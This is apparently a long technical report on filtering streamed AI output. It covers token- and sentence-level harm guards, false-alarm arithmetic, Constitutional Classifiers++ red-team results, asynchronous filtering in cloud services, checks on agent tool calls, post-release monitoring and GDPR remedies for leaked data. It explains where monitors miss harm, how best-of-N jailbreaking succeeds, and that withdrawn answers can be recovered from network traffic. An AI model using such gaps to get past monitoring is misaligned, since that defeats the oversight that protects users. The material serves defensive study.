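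| PGuard | Every token or every tenth token | 86.3% of the answers it catches flagged in the first tenth |

These results come from different tests, so they do not rank the guards.

For the Streaming Content Monitor, 18% of an average-length harmful answer is about 75 words. More than 80% of harmful answers triggered an alarm in the first 30% of their tokens. The guard still has to read every harmless answer to the end, because the next sentence could always be harmful.

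The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar data. When the PGuard researchers tested it on eight datasets, its F1 for harmful answers was 0.973 on the dataset Li and colleagues had built, but 0.782 on average. One possible reason is that the monitor had partly learned to recognise the style of a single uncensored model, which produced about two-fifths of the harmful answers collected for Li and colleagues' dataset. The harmless answers came from an existing collection.

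Qwen3Guard loses some accuracy by judging partial text. For English answers, its largest streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. Harm was harder to detect in text written by reasoning models. When Zhao and colleagues included the models' reasoning as well as their answers, the guard detected harm within 128 tokens (about five seconds at 25 tokens per second) in only about two-thirds of cases.

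Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard on the same 813 harmful answers, in which people had marked the sentence where the harm begins. StreamGuard missed 4.9% of them and Qwen3Guard missed 7.9%. The test had no harmless answers, so StreamGuard's reported F1 of 97.5 does not measure false alarms. Precision was 100% by definition, and a guard that flagged every answer immediately would have scored perfectly. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence was the first one, so the test contains few answers that turn harmful later.

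In a separate test on harmless answers to requests that sound dangerous, StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of the answers and Qwen3Guard flagged 4.6%. This suggests that StreamGuard did not improve simply by flagging more answers.

A weakness of forecasting is that the results depend on which models write the continuations. With continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of harmful answers in time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless ones. With continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The guard's decision thus depends partly on what other models would have written. If the protected model is less likely than those models to produce harmful text, the guard may stop an answer that was about to turn into a warning.

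PGuard's early detection figure excludes the harmful answers it missed. Its best version had an average F1 of 0.860 on eight tests of harmful answers, compared with 0.830 for Qwen3Guard's streaming version and 0.866 for its whole-answer version. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced output speed by at most 2.3%, whereas a large separate guard could raise the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone. However, the different versions of PGuard flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of the answers in two collections of ordinary conversations, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. PGuard also needs access to a model's internal activations and must be retrained for each model, so a company that uses someone else's model through an API cannot add it.

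### Every token or every sentence?

Yu and colleagues argue that a single token carries too little meaning for a safety decision, and that guards that check every token are therefore unstable and raise too many false alarms. SentGuard waits for a complete sentence before checking. The table compares it with Qwen3Guard's token-by-token version. A false alarm here means the guard flagged a harmless answer at any point.

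| Test set | Harm caught within two sentences, SentGuard | Same, Qwen3Guard | False alarms, SentGuard | False alarms, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe, SentGuard's own data | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

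SentGuard caught more harm early than the token guard on all five test sets. Results for false alarms were mixed. The token guard raised fewer on XSTest and WildGuardTest and almost the same number on Safe-RLHF. Its clearest disadvantage was on StreamSafe, which uses the labelling scheme SentGuard was trained on.

The measure of early detection also favours SentGuard because it counts sentences from the start of the answer instead of from the point where the harm begins. If an answer turns harmful only in its fourth sentence, a guard that reacts to the request and flags the harmless background at the start gets credit for detecting harm within two sentences, while a guard that waits for the harmful sentence does not.

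The two guards also differ in their training data, their size and their definition of harm, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of checking less often. That would require running the same guard at both intervals.

PGuard's results suggest that memory may matter more than the interval between checks. Among the answers flagged by versions that keep a running summary of earlier tokens, about 93% had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a risk score above one half. For versions that judge each position separately, the share was 60% to 69%. A guard can therefore read every token and still give fairly stable scores. PGuard can also update its summary at every token but calculate a risk score only at every tenth, which saves computation without ignoring any text.

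Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to mark sentences rather than tokens because people often disagree about the exact token where an answer becomes harmful. This is a good reason to label data and evaluate guards by sentence, but it does not show that a guard should wait for the end of a sentence before it acts.

Sentence-by-sentence and token-by-token guards are both fast enough for a model writing at an ordinary 25 tokens per second, so speed does not settle the dispute between them. One SentGuard check took 36 milliseconds, and it runs while the model writes the next sentence. The token-by-token guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The wait for a sentence to end can matter more than the time a check takes. The sentences in SentGuard's speed test averaged only about 10 tokens, which take 0.4 seconds to write, while a 60-token sentence takes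 2.4 seconds. Code and long lists may have no sentence endings.

### How false alarms add up

A guard that checks every token has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in a single answer. Suppose it raises one false alarm per 10,000 tokens of harmless text, and each alarm is independent of the others. The chance that a harmless answer of 500 tokens triggers at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{500}\approx 4.9\%$$

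The guard classifies 99.99% of individual tokens correctly, but it still stops about 5% of harmless 500-token answers and 18% of harmless 2,000-token answers. To stop no more than 0.05% of harmless 500-token answers, it could make only about one mistake per million tokens.

A guard that checks an answer less often has fewer chances to stop a harmless one by mistake. If it checks a 500-token answer once every ten tokens, it makes only 50 checks, so it can be wrong once in 1,000 checks and still stop no more than 4.9% of harmless answers. This is the best arithmetical argument for checking sentences instead of tokens, but it holds only if a sentence check is less than ten times as likely to be wrong as a token check.

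The software can also require more than one alarm. Qwen3Guard requires two in a row, and the main version of the Streaming Content Monitor required four anywhere in the answer. If errors are independent and the error rate stays the same, such rules seem to solve the problem almost completely.

| Rule for stopping an answer | Harmless 500-token answers stopped |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 20 |
| Two alarms anywhere | About 1 in 830 |
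| Two alarms in a row | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Four alarms anywhere | About 1 in 4 million |

In practice, however, false alarms are not independent. A history of chemical weapons may look suspicious for a whole paragraph, so one false alarm makes the next much more likely. If half of the harmless answers with one alarm have another immediately afterwards, stopping an answer only after two alarms in a row still stops about 2.4% of harmless answers, compared with 0.0005% if alarms were independent.

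When Li and colleagues raised the number of alarms required to flag an answer from one to ten, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because 44% of the answers were harmful, these figures imply that the share of harmless answers flagged fell from about 15% to 1.5%. This is a useful improvement, but if the alarms had been independent, requiring ten would have prevented practically all of these false flags.

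Clustering also has an advantage, because the same number of false alarms falls on fewer answers. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, the original rate of one per 10,000 tokens would affect only about 0.5% of 500-token answers.

Averaging also prevents a different kind of error, a false alarm caused by a single token's high score. Cunningham and colleagues train their classifier on the average score of the last 16 tokens. Suppose each harmless token scores −5, and the guard raises an alarm when the average is above zero. One odd token that scores +20 raises the average only to about −3.4, so the answer continues. If the text turns harmful and each new token scores +3, the average doesn't pass zero until the eleventh harmful token, which takes 0.44 seconds at 25 tokens per second. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the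 software needs to store only one number per answer.

Both methods therefore delay the alarm and can miss harm that depends on a single token. In the earlier example of a wrong medicine dose, only the number "50" is harmful, and averaging over 16 tokens would probably hide it.

A service can also make false alarms less disruptive by removing only part of the answer. HiddenGuard, which Mei, Liu and colleagues described in 2024, uses a model's internal activations to redact the tokens it classifies as harmful. They report an F1 score above 90% for detecting and redacting harmful content. For a reader with a legitimate question, a few missing words are better than an answer that breaks off. But redaction requires the guard to find the exact harmful tokens, which even human annotators struggle to agree on, and a knowledgeable reader may be able to infer the missing words from context.

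### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Another way to deal with frequent false alarms is to have each alarm trigger a second check instead of stopping the answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, work this way. They are named after their constitution, a written set of rules for what the classifiers should block. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

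In the final version, a linear probe monitors every conversation. The probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with four billion parameters.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation. The final score combines both:

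$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives a mildly suspicious score of 1 and the classifier gives a reassuring −3, the combined score is −0.8. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, meaning that it classified live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting the conversations. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the probe's alarms. If the probe had stopped answers by itself at that threshold, it would have interrupted more than one conversation in twenty.

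To measure robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for ways around the system. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high as one from an unprotected model. The table compares four systems. The exchange classifier was the first version to judge each answer together with the question instead of on its own.

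| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the version with two classifiers and no probe.

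The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But the previous-generation system they tested refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. An average over all traffic can also hide higher refusal rates for some users. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so chemists and biologists may see far more refusals than other people.

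Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but weaker evidence that it is safer than the earlier versions. With one discovery in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the measured rates of the other three systems.

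The previous version, which used two classifiers and no probe, gives another reason for caution. Testers in the paid programme found no method that worked against it on all the questions. Experts outside the programme later found one, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general launch of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

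## Checking text before or after the reader receives it

Even an accurate guard acts too late if the service has already sent the text. A streaming service can hold text in a buffer until a check has finished (synchronous filtering), but this makes readers wait. It can instead send text at once and check it in parallel (asynchronous filtering), but readers may see text that the check then rejects.

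### The two modes in Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft's cloud service Azure buffers text by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that the software collects part of the answer, runs the filters on it, and then either sends that part or returns an error. It repeats this until the answer ends, so the text arrives in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends every token immediately and runs the filters in the background. If they find a violation, Azure stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the violation signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

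Microsoft at first limited the asynchronous filter to approved customers because it could let harmful text through (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). According to the newer guide *Content streaming*, all customers can now use it. Microsoft recommends the buffer for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* also lists the asynchronous filter as a fix that users have reported for text arriving slowly and in big chunks.

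Amazon's Bedrock offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem. The guide gives no equivalent of Azure's 1,000-character limit. It also warns that Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces a phone number, for example, with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer continue, which the service can do only before it sends the number.

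Other products have different defaults. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, sends text before checking it unless the developer changes a setting, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. OpenAI's toolkit waits for the complete answer by default. If a developer turns on streaming, the checks run while the text is being sent, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that content that breaks the rules may briefly appear. A developer who moves a chatbot from Azure to either toolkit and turns on streaming without changing other settings could therefore send readers text before it is checked.

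### What fits into 1,000 characters

At about four characters per token, a 1,000-character window holds about 250 tokens. A model writing 50 tokens per second, twice the speed in the earlier examples, fills it in about five seconds. A private 12-character phone number such as 555-014-2739 at the start of the window could therefore be on the screen for about five seconds before Azure stops the stream, and stopping the stream does not remove it.

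Parallel checking blocks more of a long harmful answer than of a short one. If a 6,000-character answer is harmful from the beginning, stopping it after 1,000 characters keeps five-sixths of it from the reader. But the reader still sees about 170 words, which is enough for a short set of instructions.

A short answer can be complete before the filters finish checking it. In Microsoft's sample response to the question "What is color?", the message that the answer is complete arrives before the last filter result. In another sample, a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", one message rates a span of 991 characters safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the copyright filter later flags the same span. An application would therefore be wrong to treat the first message as clearance. Azure also reports the position up to which all checks have finished, and in this sample that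 position is still at the start of the span.

### What a buffer costs

If the buffer holds $B$ tokens, the model writes $v$ tokens per second and a check takes $c$ seconds, the first text is delayed by

$$\frac{B}{v}+c$$

At 50 tokens per second, a 50-token buffer delays the first text by one second plus the time for the check, and a 200-token buffer delays it by four. The delay does not build up, because the model can write the next chunk while the software checks the last one. The end of the answer arrives only about one check later than it would without a buffer. Given the results of Tan and colleagues, a one-second wait is unlikely to put many people off, but readers may mind that the rest of the text arrives in bursts.

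NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, in a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The streaming test sent text before checking it, so these timings do not measure how long a reader would wait for checked chunks. The buffer may save no time for short answers. For example, an answer of 120 tokens never fills a 200-token buffer, so the reader waits for the whole answer.

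Smaller chunks reduce the delay but make detection harder. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that checks on 128-token chunks may miss violations that span two chunks. By default, NVIDIA's software therefore includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in each check. This helps the detector recognise a phone number split between two chunks, but the reader may already have received the first half.

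If a number takes $L$ tokens and is equally likely to start at any token in a chunk of $B$ tokens, the chance that it is split across chunks is $(L-1)/B$. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes cuts 555-014-2739 into six tokens, so the chance is 10% with 50-token chunks and 2.5% with 200-token chunks. If every character is a separate token, these figures rise to 22% and 5.5%.

A rolling buffer avoids this problem by holding back the newest text. Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a design record for the website system TYPO3, describes one that holds the last 128 bytes, or 128 unaccented characters. Each time new text arrives, the software searches the original text again, masks any secrets it finds and releases only the text before the last 128 bytes. It therefore masks the whole key even when the key arrives in two pieces. At 50 tokens per second, the text lags by about 0.6 seconds.

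The first version of this design stopped masking after 50 kilobytes of text, so a secret late in a long answer could leak. Netresearch fixed this a day after adopting the design. The buffer can still leak part of an unusually long credential. It also cannot enforce a rule that rejects an entire answer, because most of the answer has already been sent.

NVIDIA's check can also miss weapon instructions spread over several chunks, because it covers only the current chunk and the overlap. If a list of materials appeared 600 tokens earlier, the check cannot connect it with a heating step in the current chunk. A guard that rereads the whole answer can connect the two, but by then the reader has already received the list.

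### Holding back only suspicious answers

A service can also reserve the longest delays for a few requests. When a user is potentially violating its policies, OpenAI may delay the stream while it runs additional checks, and it starts streaming the answer only if it passes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API.

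If 2% of requests wait ten seconds for such a check, the average delay across all requests is 0.2 seconds, though biologists and security analysts will probably wait more often than most users. The method also depends on the request or the user looking suspicious. The customers who asked for a pharmacy's number and received Fernando's would not have looked suspicious, so selective delays are better suited to stopping weapons instructions than to preventing accidental leaks of personal data.

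### Answers shown and then withdrawn

Some services delete an answer after the reader has seen it. In January 2025, *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek began to describe the Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the text and offered to talk about something else. It did the same when asked about the Uyghur minority.

Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, found that several of DeepSeek's detailed English answers disappeared within about two seconds of being finished. Li's article still quotes one of them, a 677-word answer about the camps in Xinjiang. At 50 tokens per second and three words for every four tokens, the model would need about 18 seconds to write it. Someone reading four words per second would have read about 80 words before the answer disappeared.

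A system can also withdraw text much sooner. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the entire text vanished as soon as the letters "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, began to show. Deleting the text this quickly hid most of his name, but it also removed the harmless names and gave the reader a strong clue about which name had caused the deletion.

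Clearing the screen does not necessarily remove the text from the user's device. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines how such services block content. According to Conference Intel's summary of the talk (2026), the researchers intercepted the traffic of five services, including DeepSeek, and found that blocked material had already reached the user's device, in some cases as nearly complete answers. Anyone who can read that traffic can save the answer even if the app removes it from the screen.

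A company that builds an application on someone else's model has to program the deletion itself. Microsoft advises customers to remove text already on display if they use the asynchronous filter, and NVIDIA also leaves deletion to the application. A user who writes their own program to receive the stream can leave the deletion out.

The DeepSeek cases concern political censorship, but deleting a dangerous answer would work the same way. A reader who doesn't expect the deletion will probably remember only part of a long set of instructions, so deleting them has some value. Deletion does little to stop an attacker who records the screen, or to protect a phone number, which takes a couple of seconds to read.

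### Checks before an agent acts

The software needs to finish checking an agent's e-mail or purchase before sending the e-mail or placing the order, because a sent e-mail cannot be taken back if a problem is found later. A purchase may be easier to reverse, depending on the seller.

The usual reason for asynchronous filtering doesn't apply to tool calls, because nobody reads them as the model writes them, and a mail program needs the full address and message before it can send anything. Holding the complete call for checking therefore adds only the time the check takes. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each intervention point. For a task with ten tool calls, checking every call and response would add one to two seconds in total.

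When Microsoft's check flags a tool call, the software does not execute it, and the agent stops until the user writes again. The feature is in preview and works only with certain tools, including Azure Functions and Bing search. If the agent uses an unsupported tool, the check has no effect even when configured, and the operator may wrongly believe it is protecting them. It is safer to execute a call only after its check is complete.

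The rule should also cover calls that only look something up. If an agent searches the web for a patient's name together with an illness, the search company receives both.

Whether a tool call is acceptable often depends on what the agent did before. An e-mail containing a diagnosis may be correct if it goes to the patient's doctor but a serious breach if it goes to anyone else. Microsoft has published a specification in which each check receives a snapshot of the session, including earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals. A clinic could use this to require approval for every outside e-mail once the agent has opened a patient file.

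### Choosing a buffer

The table assumes 50 tokens per second, four characters per token and a check that detects a violation as soon as it receives the complete passage. The delays exclude the time the check takes, except in the last row.

| Buffer | Delay before first text | Longest possible exposure | Suitable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer of 500 tokens | 10 seconds | None | Answers based on patient files |
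| 200-token chunks | 4 seconds | Start of a passage split between chunks | Advice on sensitive topics, where the check needs context |
| 50-token chunks | 1 second | Same, such as 11 of a phone number's 12 characters | General customer service |
| Rolling 128 characters | 0.6 seconds | None, if the identifier fits in the buffer | Text that may contain keys or phone numbers |
| None, with Azure's asynchronous filter | None | About 1,000 characters | Fiction and internal coding tools without personal data |
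| Complete tool call | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds for the check | None | E-mails, purchases and changes to records |

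## What monitoring and correction after release can achieve

After release, a provider has more time to review an answer and can compare many conversations. Buffers and guards must act within seconds, usually on a single conversation, and even an asynchronous filter checks only the answer it is following. The provider cannot take back what a reader has seen, but it can look for the same failure elsewhere, prevent the next one, and sometimes get leaked data removed at its source.

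### How providers review stored conversations

To review conversations later, a provider has to store them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain requests, answers and the results of automatic classifiers.

According to Microsoft, classifiers on its Azure service first label harmful text in requests and answers. Other software then tracks how often harmful content appears in each customer's use over time, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, for example because the customer repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. An AI model reviews a sample of the suspicious material. If the model's confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may take over the review. When the review confirms abuse, Microsoft e-mails the customer, who usually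 has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Microsoft says human reviewers can open only material that the system has already flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, and only with a manager's approval. Anthropic has similar rules for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved people can carry out human review, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

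These systems mainly look for customers who misuse the service, so they are poorly suited to finding accidental leaks, such as a chatbot giving out a stranger's phone number as a pharmacy's. The stranger is the person most likely to notice, and may never have used the chatbot. If they report it, the provider also learns whose number it is. But many people who get misdirected calls never find out where the callers got the number, so the provider cannot tell from reports how common the problem is.

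A provider can also look for trends without staff reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio system summarises conversations, groups similar ones and gives staff a description of each group. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a group must reach a minimum size, and an automatic check looks for private details before anyone sees the result. *Clio* (2024) describes using the system to find coordinated misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation, and to watch for problems that nobody has yet written a classifier for.

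The minimum group size protects users but also hides rare failures. If a group needs at least 1,000 conversations, a private number that appears in eight answers will never form its own group. The published results also exclude business customers, so a new kind of failure in a hospital's or bank's assistant would not appear in them.

### Harmless requests that add up

Some misuse is spread over several conversations, none of which breaks a rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack.

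Weak evidence accumulates here much as it did in the attack on the PIN. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as other users to send each suspicious request.

| Suspicious requests from one account | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 61% |

A check on a single answer can reach only the second row of the table. But even after six requests, about four in ten of these accounts belong to innocent people, so someone should review them before suspending them. The calculation also assumes that each request is independent evidence. A security tester hired to attack a client's systems might send all six, so the evidence is weaker than the table suggests.

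Repeated attempts are easier to detect. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A monitor that detects the repetition and blocks the account after 20 attempts reduces this to 18%. A monitor that checks the logs the next morning would probably be too late to prevent the harmful answer.

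Anthropic gives such attacks as a reason for its 30-day storage requirement, which has applied to its strongest models since 9 June 2026. The requirement covers even business customers who otherwise use the service without any storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and their later versions, up to 5.2, but temporarily exempts some organisations.

OpenAI proposes a different solution to the same problem. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but cannot open the conversation. Anthropic has since announced a similar option. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with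 our customers* explains that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because serious misuse can involve several sessions and accounts.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | Flagged material in the customer's region | Authorised Microsoft employees |
| Microsoft, modified monitoring | Not stored for human review | Nobody at Microsoft |
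| Anthropic, 30-day storage | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A few approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Optionally in the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted with the customer's keys | The customer, who may choose to share it |

Leaving the review to customers works well when they want to find the person responsible, such as a thief using a bank's stolen credentials, but less well when the customer is responsible. OpenAI can still act on the alert's category and severity, but it would have to decide without reading the text. Microsoft warns that its own detection may be less accurate without human review.

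The three companies describe these procedures but give no figures on how much misuse the procedures find or miss, so it is not yet possible to tell how much less accurate the more private arrangements are.

### Estimating the leak rate from a sample

Flags and reports produce a list of known failures, but a provider needs a random sample to estimate how many there are in total. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no leak. If the true leak rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

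$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

Statisticians call the shortcut $3/n$ the rule of three.

| Random answers checked without finding a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks still possible in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if a sample of 3,000 answers contains no leaks, a service that produces ten million answers a day could still be leaking data in 10,000 of them. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

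The limit also holds only if the reviewers recognise every leak. If they catch only 80%, the 0.1% limit applies just to the leaks they can recognise, and the limit for all leaks rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 in a million. The correction could be much larger for misattributed phone numbers, because a reviewer would have to look up each number to notice the error.

Reviewers can learn more by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million answers. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged answers and find 100 leaks, which suggests about 2,000 leaks among the 10,000. They also check 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged answers and find none, so the detector has missed at most about 990. Ignoring sampling error in the first figure, the total is between 2,000 and 3,000 leaks, and the detector's recall is at least two-thirds. Checking only flagged answers would have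 shown that about one in five contains a leak, but not how many leaks the detector misses.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations conflicts with the privacy rules described above, which let human reviewers see only suspicious material, because nothing went wrong in most of the sampled conversations. The provider can ask users for permission, although those who agree may not be typical, or have a model check the sample and correct the results for the share of problems it misses. Under one of its storage options, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests, along with flagged content, for automated safety review.

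Random samples are of little use for finding failures as rare as the one in the earlier password example, so providers depend on targeted tests and on reports from people who run into the problem.

### Following one leaked phone number

Suppose Marta, a teacher, starts getting calls meant for a pharmacy. One caller tells her that a chatbot gave out her number. She reports this to the chatbot's provider, ideally with the caller's question, the date and a screenshot, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

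The provider can search its stored answers for her number in every likely format. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, the search will miss older leaks. The misdirected calls to Fernando, the Spanish engineer, began in August, so by the end of October a search of 30-day logs would have missed the answers that led to the first calls. If the customer has chosen not to store anything, there may be nothing to search.

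An investigator then asks the pharmacy question many times with web search on and off. If Marta's number appears in 12 of 200 answers with search on and in none of 200 with search off, the likely source is a web page. The model may still have memorised the number, because by the rule of three, zero appearances in 200 answers are consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%.

The quickest remedy is to block the number. The block has to cover every common way of spacing the digits and, unlike ChatGPT's name blocks, every product that uses the model. The investigator should then repeat the test and check what the chatbot gives out instead, since blocking Marta's number could lead it to give another wrong one. A rule that the chatbot may give a pharmacy's number only if it matches the one on the pharmacy's website would also protect other people, including those who have not reported anything.

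If a web page lists the number wrongly, the page's owner has to correct it. The search engine may keep the old version in its index until it revisits the page, and the chatbot provider may hold another copy. Removing the page from the index leaves the page itself online, where another search engine can still find it. Chatbot conversations can also end up in search indexes. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) reports that publicly shared Claude chats appeared in search results in July 2026, some of them containing API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and CVs.

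The owner of an exposed API key can cancel it, which makes every copy useless. Marta could change her phone number, but she would have to tell everyone who has the old one. A patient whose diagnosis leaks has no similar remedy, because the diagnosis cannot be replaced.

Correcting the page does not help if the model memorised the number. The provider can remove the number from the training data for the next model, but the current one keeps it in its weights, the learned parameters. Editing the weights is possible but unreliable, as the test of GRACE showed. If anyone can download the model, neither the provider's block nor any later repair affects copies people already have.

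### Is a block enough under the GDPR?

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, under certain conditions, to have their data erased (Article 17). Article 5 also requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. These rules are easy to apply to a customer database, where each person has a record, but a language model has no such record that an engineer could open and change.

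The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over this difficulty. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts.

The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The story was false, but it included the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT later began searching the web when asked about people, and stopped calling him a murderer. noyb argues this is not enough, because the false data may still be in the system and the GDPR covers data a company holds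 internally as well as data it shares. It wants the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

Whether blocking personal data in outputs is a complete remedy depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that it does not, and that people's rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, an effective block could be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, which regulators must assess case by case.

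Under this test, extraction experiments like those by Hayes and colleagues become legal evidence. A model that completes a private phone number from a known prompt would have difficulty passing. But the opinion does not settle whether adding a filter to a model that fails counts as erasure.

In its 2025 guidance on people's rights over AI models, the French regulator, CNIL, expects developers to retrain a model where this is proportionate. Where it is not, CNIL accepts filters on the output if the company can show that they work. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of people who have complained. Such a list can also draw attention to the people on it, as ChatGPT's name blocks did.

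The argument for doing more than blocking an output is stronger for memorised data than for invented claims. If a model has memorised Marta's number, an attacker may get around the filter, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. The murder story may never have been stored as a statement, because ChatGPT may have combined a few true details with a plausible continuation. In that case there is no specific false record to erase, and the remedy has to change what the model writes.

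Lawyers also disagree about when an invented claim is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the claim appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen included his full name and a prison sentence, so a reader could easily have taken it as fact.

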